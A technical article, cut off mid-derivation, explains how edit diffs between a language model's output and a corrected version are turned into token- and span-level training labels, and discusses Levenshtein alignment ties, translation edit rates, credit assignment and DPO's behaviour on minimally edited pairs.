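# Token-level and span-level rewards derived from edit diffs

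## What a correction can teach a language model

Token-level and span-level rewards derived from edit diffs are a kind of feedback for training language models. They are based on a text the model produced, called the *original*, and a *correction*, which is a version of that text edited by a person or another model. The *edit diff* is the list of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original into the correction, and a *changed span* is a run of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) that the diff marks. These methods train the model to avoid the wording the editor removed and favour the wording the editor added, and they give little or no weight to what the editor left unchanged. Most other feedback is a single verdict on a whole text. A correction seems to offer more because it seems to show which words are faulty, and the value of these methods depends on how often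 the changed words are the faulty ones.

### How developers train a language model

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each usually a short word or a part of a longer one. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a name for such a rule for choosing the next action: a *policy*, with the symbol π. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field, spells out the correspondence. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives only at the end. The log-probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum with one term for each of its $T$ tokens:

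$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that some terms in this sum rise and others fall. The methods differ in how they decide which.

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the simplest method. Developers collect example answers and train the model to predict each token of an example from the tokens before it. The loss on a token, which training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it: 0.69 for a token at 50 per cent, 4.6 for a token at 1 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as a per-token update and contrasts it with methods that also show the model which responses to avoid. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples doesn't show the model what to avoid.

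Reinforcement learning from human feedback supplies one. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better, a judgment that is often easier to collect than an expert's own answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A *reward model*, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, then learns to score answers in agreement with those choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of an annotator preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

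$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. The formula does not include the annotator's reason for the choice.

*Proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, then trains the policy against the reward model. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its *advantage*, an estimate of how much better that choice was than the average one. A clipping rule limits how far one update can usefully move a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*. To estimate advantages, PPO also trains a value function, a network that predicts the final reward from each point in the answer. In Lambert's example, an answer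 earns a reward of 0.73. The value function predicted 0.45 early in the answer and 0.73 at its end, so the early token has an advantage of 0.28 and the last one has an advantage of zero. PPO therefore gives tokens different advantages, but the differences come from the value function's predictions, and no person has marked which words were good or bad. A later algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), drops the value function. It samples several answers to one prompt, compares each answer's reward with the group's average and gives every token of an answer the same advantage.

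*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, does without both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the policy that maximises reward minus the drift penalty and solve for the reward. Up to a term that depends on the prompt alone, the reward of an answer equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the policy itself can go into the Bradley–Terry formula. Write $\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for an answer's gain in log-probability over the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pairs in the dataset. The loss is then

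$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and β is a constant that controls how close the policy stays to the reference. If the two models are identical at the start of training, both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69 for any pair. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly have more weight in the update. Within a pair, however, all tokens of the preferred answer share one upward coefficient, and all tokens of the rejected answer share one downward coefficient.

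These training methods can use corrections without modification. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes using a correction either as an example to imitate or as the preferred response in a DPO pair, with the original as the rejected response. The two responses in a DPO pair are usually sampled independently from the model, but here the preferred one is an edited version of the rejected one.

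### One score for many tokens

*Credit assignment* is the task of deciding how much each token contributed to the quality of the whole output. Zhang defines a token's credit strictly, as the change in expected reward when a stated alternative replaces the token and the text continues from that point under the same conditions. Measuring this for every token of every answer would require a great many extra continuations, so the common algorithms use far fewer.

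In the standard set-up, given as an equation in *S2T-RLHF* (2026), the reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole answer. Without discounting, as is usual for language models, that score contributes to the advantage of every earlier token. The advantages then often share a sign, so a correct phrase can become less likely along with the mistake beside it. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives an example in which a database query fails only because it reads from a table named "telefone" when the table's real name is "phone". The penalty still applies to the entire response, where credit from other rewards can outweigh it.

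Longer answers make the problem worse. By Zhang's figures, an answer to a school-level mathematics problem runs to about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. In one set-up for software repair, agents used about 131,000 tokens per task. Zhang calls a uniform advantage "a crude approximation" that still works for shorter texts, so not every whole-answer method should be treated as broken. The problem remains open. Zhang counts 56 methods for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026 that change how credit reaches individual actions, and *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (October 2026) still starts from the single shared coefficient.

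A correction seems to offer a way around the difficulty. Like a ranking, it indicates that a text was not good enough, but it also shows which words somebody changed and which they kept. A developer can use this information to set a *token-level reward*, a separate number for each token, or a *token weight*, a factor that increases or decreases a token's share in a loss such as DPO's.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, make the case most explicitly. They work with models that describe images, and they split the difference between a preferred and an inferior answer into three parts:

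$$Y=Y_p+Y_s+Y_n$$

Two independently written answers differ in three ways. $Y_p$ is the behaviour that people truly prefer, such as describing only what the image shows. $Y_s$ is a shallow pattern that happens to accompany the preferred answers, such as frequent use of certain words. $Y_n$ is the ordinary variation in how people word the same thought. A model that learns $Y_s$ is rewarded for the shallow pattern instead of the preferred behaviour, and $Y_n$ means the developer must collect more data for the model to learn $Y_p$. Yu and colleagues therefore had annotators rewrite only the segments that described something false, on average 2.65 segments in a response of 64.4 words. They argue that the resulting pairs contain $Y_p$ and exclude the other two.

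The argument is sound if the annotators changed only false descriptions. Their task made that fairly easy, since they had the image to check against and a specific kind of fault to look for. An editor who is simply asked to improve an answer has much more freedom in what to change.

### An answer about the Earth's crust

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, give an example that is short enough to inspect word by word. They asked for minimal edits to the less preferred answers in an existing dataset, in order to train a reward model that scores single tokens. Their opening figure shows a question about the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, with a model's answer and its revision. Divided into parts, the two texts read:

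| Part | Original | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and iron. | The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and aluminum. |
| Sentence 2, first clause | Oxygen combines with other elements to form oxides | (no change) |
| Sentence 2, second clause | and silicon is the most common minermal group to form ricks like quartz. | (no change) |
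| Sentence 3, opening | Iron is vital for forming many minerals | Aluminum is vital for forming many minerals |
| Sentence 3, middle | and rocks, | and is significant in the crust's overall composition, found in clays and feldspars, |
| Sentence 3, end | contributing to the Earth's magnetic field and core composition. | contributing to the crust's structure and stability. |

The first change is what an advocate of the method would hope for, because the error was in one word out of 49 and the editor replaced that word. The change from "iron" to "aluminum" is correct. An Open University table puts aluminium at 8.3 per cent of the crust by mass and iron at 5.0 per cent, behind oxygen and silicon.

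Sentence 3 is a different matter. Iron does help to form many minerals and rocks, and it does make up most of the Earth's core. The original sentence was true. It had to go because the first sentence no longer mentioned iron, and a paragraph that names aluminium and then explains iron would make no sense. The rewriting is thus a consequence of the first repair. By count, most of the changed words are in this sentence, so a method that penalises every removed word alike spends most of its penalty on a true statement. (One can defend some of that penalty, since the magnetic field has little to do with a question about the crust, but that is a complaint about relevance.)

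Text that an edit diff marks as unchanged may be correct, or the editor may have overlooked a fault or seen it and left it because the instruction was to change little. In the published figure, the misspellings "minermal" and "ricks" appear in both the original and the correction. Perhaps whoever drew the figure mistyped them, but the pair of texts is faulty either way. The clause around them, also unchanged, is muddled. Silicon is an element, not a mineral group, and quartz, which the University of Minnesota's *Silica Group of Silicate Minerals* gives as silicon dioxide, is a mineral, not a rock.

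### What a changed span may record

A changed span can mark an error, as with "iron" in the first sentence. If every changed span did, a developer could use the diff to decide which tokens to reward or penalise.

A diff can also mark the place that was easiest to repair. Suppose the editor had wanted to make the first sentence true with as little work as possible. They could have written "Three of the four most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and iron", which is true by the Open University's figures and requires no change to the third sentence. The diff would mark a few words at the start of the sentence and leave "iron" unmarked. A model trained on it would be penalized for "The three" but not for the mistake about iron. The changes actually made to the third sentence are another example, because they show how far the repair had to spread.

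Finally, a correction may teach the model the editor's taste. Xu and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude-2 as their editor. They prompted it to make the response more helpful with minimal changes, but did not ask it to remove errors. In one of their further examples, an explanation of a machine-learning technique, Claude-2 changed "real or fake" to "real or artificially generated". Xu and colleagues describe this in the caption as an edit of words that may cause safety issues. It could just as well be a *preferential edit*, one that reflects how the editor likes to write and repairs no error. A reader cannot tell which it is from the two texts alone.

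When the editor is also the user, the developer may want the model to learn that person's style, so edits that reflect taste are not always noise. But rewards that teach style have different uses from rewards that teach facts, and a diff marks both kinds of edit the same way. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that the edits improve the response. A correction can improve the response overall even if many of the words the editor removed were harmless, so showing that the removed tokens were bad requires separate evidence.

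A higher score after training on corrections is weak evidence for that step, because a judge may prefer the new model for its accuracy or its style. Results are stronger evidence when the three readings predict different outcomes, for instance when annotators mark the errors in the same text without rewriting it, or when several editors correct the same original.

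## How a diff turns two texts into labelled tokens

A correction usually arrives as a finished text, without a record of the editor's keystrokes. A program therefore has to reconstruct the edit diff by finding the shortest list of changes that turns the original into the correction. Several lists can be equally short, and the one the program picks can determine which words a training method penalises.

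### The Levenshtein distance

The *Levenshtein distance* is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Let the original be $a_1\dots a_m$ and the correction $b_1\dots b_n$, and write $D(i,j)$ for the distance between the first $i$ tokens of the original and the first $j$ tokens of the correction. Then $D(i,0)=i$, because reaching an empty text means deleting everything, and likewise $D(0,j)=j$. Every other value follows from three neighbours:

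$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{delete } a_i\\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{insert } b_j\\ D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j] & \text{pair } a_i \text{ with } b_j\end{cases}$$

The square bracket is 1 if the two tokens differ, which makes the pairing a substitution, and 0 if they are the same, in which case the token is kept. Suppose an editor corrects "the the cat" to "the cat". The table of distances is small enough to fill in by hand:

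| | (empty) | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| the (first) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the (second) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom-right cell gives the distance, 1. To recover the edits, the program starts there and steps back through the cells that produced each value, which is called *traceback*. The first step pairs "cat" with "cat", which adds nothing to the distance, and leads to the 1 in the row of the second "the". Two routes produce that 1. One starts from the 0 above it and deletes the second "the", and the other keeps the second "the" and deletes the first.

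Both scripts contain one deletion and yield the same correction, but they teach a language model different things. The model writes from left to right, so "the" was a reasonable first word and the mistake was to write it again. Programs break such ties with a fixed order of preference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Computer Assisted Translation with Neural Quality Estimation and Automatic Post-Editing*, give a traceback that tries a replacement first, then an insertion, then a deletion, and keeps the token only if none of these accounts for the value in the cell. On this example it deletes the second "the".

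The first sentence of the answer about the Earth's crust has only one shortest script. With punctuation marks as separate tokens, the labels are:

| Original | The | three | most | abundant | elements | are | oxygen | , | silicon | , | and | iron | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correction** | The | three | most | abundant | elements | are | oxygen | , | silicon | , | and | aluminum | . |
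| **Edit** | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | substitute | keep |
| **Label** | OK | OK | OK | OK | OK | OK | OK | OK | OK | OK | OK | BAD | OK |

### When two scripts are equally short

The third sentence, which the editor largely rewrote, is less tidy. If the program splits the text only at spaces, the original sentence has 18 tokens, the correction has 27, and the shortest script has 18 edits. At least two very different scripts reach that number:

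| Words in the original | One shortest script | Another shortest script |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | replace | replace |
| is vital for forming many minerals and | keep | keep |
| rocks, | replace | replace |
| contributing to | keep | replace with "significant in" |
| the | keep | keep |
| Earth's magnetic field | replace or delete | replace |
| and | keep | keep |
| core composition. | replace or delete | replace |
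| Words marked as changed | 7 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

The traceback that Wang and colleagues print marks "contributing to" as wrong, though few readers would say the editor replaced it, since the phrase also appears in the correction, just before the new ending. Keeping the phrase leaves six original words to match against the last four words of the correction, which requires two deletions. Replacing it with "significant in" avoids those deletions but changes two words that could have been kept, so the totals are equal. The traceback breaks the tie in favor of replacements.

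Other reasonable settings keep the phrase "contributing to". Many file-comparison programs do not allow substitutions and keep as many tokens as possible, which here means 11 words, including those two. Treating commas and full stops as separate tokens also removes the tie, because the shortest script then has 19 edits and always keeps the phrase. A developer who penalises the removed words may never notice that the handling of commas determined whether two harmless words were penalised.

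### Words missing from the original

An insertion raises a different problem, because the original contains no token to label for the missing word. Machine translation researchers met this problem in *quality estimation*, the task of judging a translation without a reference translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly competitions in quality estimation, and the organisers derive word labels from *post-editing*, the correction of machine translations by hand.

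*MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for a dataset that WMT used in these competitions. The program Tercom aligns the translation with its post-edited version. Each translated word is tagged OK if the post-editor kept it and BAD if they deleted or replaced it. The gaps between words, including the positions before the first word and after the last, are tagged BAD if the post-editor inserted at least one word there and OK otherwise. A translation of $T$ words has $T$ word tags and $T+1$ gap tags, in the notation of *Quality Estimation without Human-labeled Data* (Tuan, El-Kishky and colleagues, 2021). The first crust sentence would have 13 word tags and 14 gap tags, and only the tag on "iron" would be BAD.

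The dataset also tags the source text. A source word is BAD if it has no counterpart in the translation or if the post-editor removed its counterpart, so the tags show which source words led to translation errors.

BAD gaps are much rarer than BAD words. In the human-edited data that Tuan and colleagues used, 27.8 per cent of the words and 4.7 per cent of the gaps were BAD for English to German, against 54.2 and 8.4 per cent for English to Chinese. The gap percentages understate how much text was missing, because a gap gets one tag however many words are missing. In the third crust sentence, the editor added twelve tokens around "and rocks," (with commas as separate tokens), and a single BAD gap can stand for all of them. Ties also affect the position of that gap, since the script can put the new words before "and" and replace "rocks" with "feldspars", or put them after "rocks" and replace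 "rocks" with "is".

Gap tags are awkward for training because a language model never generates a gap. The token closest to a mistake is the one right after the gap, which the model wrote where the missing word belonged. Under the WMT rule, that token is tagged OK if the editor kept it, so a method that uses only the original's word tags doesn't penalize omissions. The model has to learn about them from the words inserted in the correction.

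### Moved phrases and the edit rate

Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving a phrase. Its script has to delete the phrase in one place and insert it in another, or overwrite everything in between. *Translation Edit Rate*, or TER, adds a *shift*, which moves a run of neighbouring words any distance at the cost of a single edit. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define it as

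$$\text{TER}=\frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{average number of words in the reference translations}}$$

and count edits to whichever reference is closest. In their example, a system writes "this week the saudis denied information published in the new york times". The reference is "saudi arabia denied this week information published in the american new york times". One shift moves "this week", two substitutions turn "the saudis" into "saudi arabia", and one insertion adds "american". Four edits over 13 words give a TER of 31 per cent. Without shifts the shortest script has six edits, and it replaces all five opening words, among them "this week" and "denied", which both sentences contain.

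Finding the best set of shifts is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Snover and colleagues use a greedy search instead. Their program repeatedly applies the shift that most reduces the remaining distance until no shift reduces it, then computes the ordinary distance for what is left. The result can be higher than the true minimum. The program even accepts a shift that saves exactly one edit, which gains nothing overall, because Snover and colleagues found the resulting alignments more correct.

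How a program treats shifts matters for labels because reordering is common. Bilingual volunteers who inspected machine translations for Tuan and colleagues reported that most of the wrong insertions and deletions came from word order, as in "on 2020 in california" for "in california on 2020". The Levenshtein distance between these phrases is four, whether the edit script replaces all four words or deletes two and reinserts them elsewhere. Replacing them labels four words BAD, while deleting and reinserting labels only two words and a gap BAD.

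*Human-targeted* TER, or HTER, is the edit rate between a translation and its own correction. Snover and colleagues had annotators edit each output until it was fluent and had the same meaning as the references, and coached them to make few edits. The average edit rate was 49.6 per cent against four independently written references and 33.5 per cent against the corrections. Comparing each output with its own correction thus removed about a third of the apparent errors, which is a good reason to derive labels from corrections rather than from independently written references.

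Papers compute HTER with different denominators. Snover and colleagues divided by the average length of the independent references, so that annotators could not lower the score by writing long corrections. Wang and colleagues divide by the length of the post-edited text, and Tuan and colleagues describe dividing by the length of the translation.

HTER measures how much the editor changed, which is different from how bad the translation was. Fomicheva and colleagues compared it with direct assessment, in which professional translators rate a translation from 0 to 100. One Chinese translation of an English sentence about a man in a cage rubbing rusted bars translated "bars" as "pub". It was rated 33, but its HTER was only 0.33, and even that included unrelated changes to the verb for rubbing and the form of the full stop. Another translation was rated 73 but had an HTER of 1.00, because the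 post-editor had rewritten a literal but accurate sentence to make it more fluent. Across ten language pairs, the correlation between rating and HTER ranged from −0.76 for Romanian to English down to −0.14 for English to Japanese.

### Words, subwords and characters

The program also needs a unit of comparison. Characters are too small for most purposes. The shortest character-level edit script from "iron" to "aluminum" has seven edits and keeps either the "i" or the "n", so only three of the four letters in "iron" would be labelled wrong, even though the whole word is wrong. Whole words can be too large, because a misspelt ending marks the entire word as wrong.

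Training labels eventually have to apply to a language model's own tokens, which are called *subwords*. One method is to split both texts into subwords and then align them, but this can match a piece of one word with the same piece of an unrelated word. Ding, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021) tried this method in *Levenshtein Training for Word-level Quality Estimation* and found that converting the resulting tags back to words introduced a 10 per cent error.

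Their remedy uses both alignments. If a word's word-level tag is OK, all its subwords and the gaps between them are tagged OK. If the word-level tag is BAD and the subword alignment marks at least one of the word's subwords as BAD, the subword tags are kept. If the subword alignment marks none of a BAD word's subwords as BAD, all of them become BAD. The repaired tags always convert back to the correct word tags. In one comparison, they raised a quality-estimation model's accuracy, measured by the correlation explained below, from 0.551 to 0.562.

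*BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) uses the simpler method of aligning subwords directly, to get one tag for each input unit of COMET, a neural network that scores translations. It compares each translation with a reference instead of a post-edit. The tags raised COMET's average rank correlation with human judgments from 0.321 to 0.334. Unrepaired subword tags can evidently still be useful as an extra input, because the network can learn how much weight to give them. A training loss that uses them as fixed penalties does not allow this adjustment.

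### Can another program reproduce the tags?

If the labels depend on so many settings, two programs might disagree about the same correction. Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026), in *INDICQE-APE*, provide a large test. They combined existing data for nine language pairs, eight of which involve a language of South Asia, and recomputed the published word tags from the translations and post-edits alone. They measured agreement by the *Matthews correlation*. With BAD as the positive class, and TP, TN, FP and FN for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, it is

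$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The correlation between the recomputed and published tags was 0.963 over 633,988 tokens, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The tags differed on about 1.7 per cent of tokens, or roughly 11,000. Plain accuracy would be too generous a measure here, because a program that tagged every token OK would score 63 per cent.

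Agreement was lowest for English to Malayalam (0.898) and English to Marathi (0.929), and highest for the three pairs translated into English (0.969 to 0.973). Kanojia and colleagues link this to word structure. Malayalam and Marathi often express in one word what English expresses in several, so one wrong ending makes a long word BAD. Across the seven pairs with published tags, agreement fell as the number of subwords per word rose, with a rank correlation of −0.927.

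Word structure explains why the tags are coarse in these languages, but it does not fully explain the disagreement. The rule is deterministic, so the same tokens and the same alignment program give the same tags in any language. The inputs or the software must therefore have differed. Tokenisation is an obvious possible cause, but it does not seem to explain the low agreement in Malayalam. Moses, the default tokeniser in the standard recipe, reproduces only 66 per cent of the published token sequences and 31 per cent of those in Malayalam. IndicNLP, a tokeniser made for Indian languages, reproduces 96 per cent overall and practically all of those in Malayalam, yet agreement on the Malayalam tags is still the lowest of any pair.

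The remaining possible causes are the tokenisation of the post-edits, the treatment of shifts and the choice among equally short scripts. Ties may be more common where few whole words match exactly, as in the rewritten crust sentence, but this is a guess because Kanojia and colleagues do not trace individual tokens to a cause. The figure of 0.963 shows that developers who follow the same rule carefully will get nearly the same labels. It does not measure how well the tags match the errors a human annotator would mark, which other studies examine.

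### Finer labels and longer spans

The tag BAD combines a word that needs a replacement with a word that should simply go. Wang and colleagues separate the two and include missing words in the same set of labels, with one integer for each token of the original:

| Label | Name | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kept | leave the token |
| −1 | erroneous | replace the token |
| 0 | redundant | delete the token |
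| k, greater than 1 | missing | keep the token and insert k − 1 tokens after it |

Unlike a gap tag, the last label records how many words are missing. But it attaches them to the token before the gap, so the scheme can't record words missing from the very start of a text. *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance* (2022) describes a related refinement that splits BAD into replacement and insertion tags. When a source word's translation is missing, the method links that source word to the two translated words on either side of a gap and marks the gap for insertion.

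For credit assignment, these distinctions show which tokens the correction lets us compare. It supplies a replacement for an erroneous token at the same position, such as "aluminum" for "iron", but the only alternative to a redundant token is whatever follows the deletion.

Developers can also merge neighbouring changes into a changed span and treat it as one unit. The simplest rule joins edits that have no kept token between them. At the end of the third crust sentence, this rule produces two spans, "Earth's magnetic field" and "core composition", because the editor kept the "and" between them. A looser rule joins edits across a single kept word. It produces one span here, which is closer to how the editor probably worked but also penalises the harmless "and".

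The choice affects how much of the total penalty goes to the actual mistake. With commas as separate tokens, the diff of the whole crust answer marks eight original words as changed. The word "iron" in the first sentence receives an eighth of the penalty if each word counts equally. If each span counts equally, it receives a fifth under the strict rule and a quarter under the looser one.

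## What theory says about credit at the changed tokens

Counting by words or by spans only changes how a method divides its penalty. Reinforcement learning's standard for whether the changed words should be penalized at all is the advantage, which is defined without reference to an editor. A label derived from edits agrees with the advantage only under certain premises, and short examples show how easily those premises fail.

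### The advantage of a token

Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus all tokens before position $t$, and let $y_t$ be the token the model writes there. The advantage of that token is

$$A(s_t,y_t)=Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the expected reward of the finished answer before the model picks its next token, and $Q(s_t,y_t)$ is the expected reward after it picks $y_t$ and continues as usual. A token has a negative advantage if writing it makes a good answer less likely. The size of the advantage depends on what the model tends to write afterwards, so an error that it nearly always corrects later has only a small negative advantage.

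An edit-derived label comes from comparing two finished texts, so it depends on the repair one editor chose and not on how the model might have continued. The labels fall on the tokens with negative advantages only if the editor finds every error and changes nothing else, and only if there is a single smallest repair. If there are several, two equally careful editors could label the same text differently.

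### Three corrections that test the premises

Suppose a model writes "The results of the study shows", and the reward is 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 otherwise. After "The results of the study", the model writes "show" 90 per cent of the time and "shows" the rest of the time. The expected reward before the verb is therefore 0.9, and "shows" has an advantage of −0.9. Suppose also that "result" and "results" are equally likely after "The", and that sentences beginning "The result" are grammatical 95 per cent of the time. The expected reward after "The" is then 0.925, so "results" has an advantage of only −0.025, and almost all the negative credit goes to the verb.

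An editor who changes "shows" to "show" produces a label that agrees with this. An editor who changes "results" to "result" makes an equally small repair, finds the only error and touches nothing else, but the diff marks a noun that was harmless when the model wrote it. (If the study had only one result, the noun would be the mistake. The two texts don't settle that.)

Omissions cause a different problem, because the diff can label a gap instead of the token that deserves the blame. For example, a model writes "The bridge is safe" about a bridge that inspectors have found unsafe. If an editor replaces "safe" with "unsafe", the diff labels "safe" BAD. If the editor inserts "not" instead, the diff labels the gap before "safe" BAD and "safe" itself OK, although the advantage of "safe" is just as negative. In a language with no word for "unsafe", the insertion might be the single smallest repair.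 The three premises are therefore sufficient for omissions only if the developer also moves the gap's label to the next token. When an answer stops too early, the next token is the end-of-text token.

In a calculation, the error may come long before the place where somebody notices it. Take the answer "Three boxes of 12 pencils hold 38 pencils. After giving away 8, she has 30." The editor checks only the last number and changes 30 to 28. Suppose the model writes the correct product, 36, in 80 per cent of its attempts and then reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time, but recovers from 38 only 5 per cent of the time. The expected reward before the product is 0.73, so "38" has an advantage of −0.68. The final "30" has an advantage of only −0.05, since the answer was already almost certain to be wrong. Yet the diff labels "30" BAD and "38" OK. The corrected answer also now implies that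 38 − 8 = 28, and supervised fine-tuning on it would teach the model to make that mistake.

### What DPO does with a minimally edited pair

Ordinary DPO needs no token labels, but a minimally edited pair still determines which tokens it affects. Divide the original into a shared opening $p$, the removed words $b$ and a shared ending $s$. The correction consists of $p$, the inserted words $g$ and $s$. Let $\delta(\cdot\mid\cdot)$ be the gain in log-probability over the reference model for a stretch of text in its context. The margin that DPO tries to increase is then

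$$\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)=\underbrace{\delta(p\mid x)-\delta(p\mid x)}_{\text{opening}}+\underbrace{\delta(g\mid x,p)-\delta(b\mid x,p)}_{\text{edit}}+\underbrace{\delta(s\mid x,p,g)-\delta(s\mid x,p,b)}_{\text{ending}}$$

The opening has the same tokens in the same contexts on both sides, so its terms and their gradients cancel exactly. The terms for the edit and the ending do not cancel. The ending has the same words on both sides, but they follow the inserted words on one side and the removed words on the other.

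Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, derive the same result for models that fill in structured records, where the preferred and the rejected output often differ in a few tokens. They warn that the surviving part of the update can be spread over brackets, field names and other tokens that decide nothing, which they call *gradient dilution*. In their setting the tokens after the difference are mostly formatting, so the complaint is reasonable. In ordinary prose, the ending can contain the real mistake, as one of the three test cases shows:

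| Correction | Token with the lowest advantage | Original word labelled BAD | Main places where DPO's downward push survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "results" to "result" | "shows" | "results" | "results" after "The"; "shows" after the plural subject |
| "is safe" to "is not safe" | "safe" | none | "safe" after "is" |
| "30" to "28" | "38" | "30" | "30" |

When the editor changes the noun, DPO still lowers the probability of "shows" after "The results of the study" and raises it after "The result of the study". This teaches agreement correctly, and a method that ignores every unchanged token would miss it. DPO also handles the missing "not", since it compares "not" with "safe" directly after "The bridge is". It gives no direct signal about the faulty product, because "38" is in the shared opening and cancels. The same is true of any error that the editor overlooks before the first change.

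### Why the correction itself can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the margin. A correction that gains 1 in log-probability while the original loses 1 has the same margin as a correction that loses 1 while the original loses 3. In the second case, the loss improves even though the model has become less likely to write the correction. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and two others for the finding that it occurs particularly when the two responses differ in only a few tokens.

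A toy model shows how similar contexts can cause it. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and training changes only the model's output layer. One word of the shared ending has probability $a$ after the correction and $c$ after the original. Let ρ be the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two contexts, with 1 for identical ones (both representations have length 1). A small training step on this word's terms changes its log-probability after the correction in proportion to

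$$(1-a)\big[(1-a)-\rho(1-c)\big]$$

The term $(1-a)$ inside the bracket is the intended upward push. The term $\rho(1-c)$ is the downward push from the original's context, which carries over because the two contexts are similar. With $a=0.9$, $c=0.6$ and $\rho=0.9$, the bracket is −0.26, so the word becomes less likely even after the correction. The margin still grows because the word falls almost five times as fast after the original. Unfortunately, this happens when the ending already fits the correction better than it fits the original, which is what one would hope for after a good edit.

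In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), DPO drives the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response towards zero. In the same case, the *Smaug* penalty, which applies when the chosen response loses probability, stops that probability from falling but doesn't raise it. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response works better. *InfoPO* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the rejected response's gradient, which becomes extremely large as the response's probability approaches zero. This explanation seems incomplete because the gradient of a probability shrinks along with the probability, and the two effects offset each other in the gradient of the logarithm.

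The likelihood of preferred responses can fall during DPO without anything being wrong. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over texts sampled from the reference model is zero at the start of training and negative for any policy that differs from the reference model. Developers often fine-tune on the preferred responses before running DPO. Those responses then resemble the reference model's output, so their average likelihood has to fall. In an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of the chosen summaries fell during DPO if the model had first been fine-tuned on them, and stayed above zero if it hadn't. This argument is about averages and applies equally to pairs of very different and near-identical responses, so it can't show that a fall in the likelihood of a particular correction is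 harmless.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports cases in which the lost probability moved to responses with the opposite meaning, including in models being trained to refuse unsafe requests. Its theory attributes these failures to pairs that are similar in the model's internal representations, and filtering out the most similar pairs prevented them. It recommends collecting sufficiently distinct preferences, whereas a minimal editing constraint makes pairs less distinct. *DCRM* (2025) is closer to the case for minimal edits. It hypothesizes that good pairs combine many desired differences with a small total distance, which it measures partly by Levenshtein distance.

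The two positions are compatible if one separates the data from the loss. A minimally edited pair can show very clearly what to change and still be a bad input for ordinary DPO. The effect seems to vary. Fodeh and colleagues trained six models with ordinary DPO on record pairs that differed in few tokens. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores for labelling messages between patients and clinicians changed by −5.1 to +3.4 points. The theory shows that DPO can make good text less likely, but these results don't support the prediction that it will always ruin a model trained on small edits.

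### When the shared opening stops cancelling

Several remedies change the coefficients on individual tokens, and this can undo the exact cancellation of the opening. Dividing each response's score by its length is one example, which the DPO variant SimPO uses to keep length from dominating the comparison. If the correction has $T_w$ tokens and the original $T_l$, each token of the shared opening keeps the coefficient

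$$\frac{1}{T_w}-\frac{1}{T_l}$$

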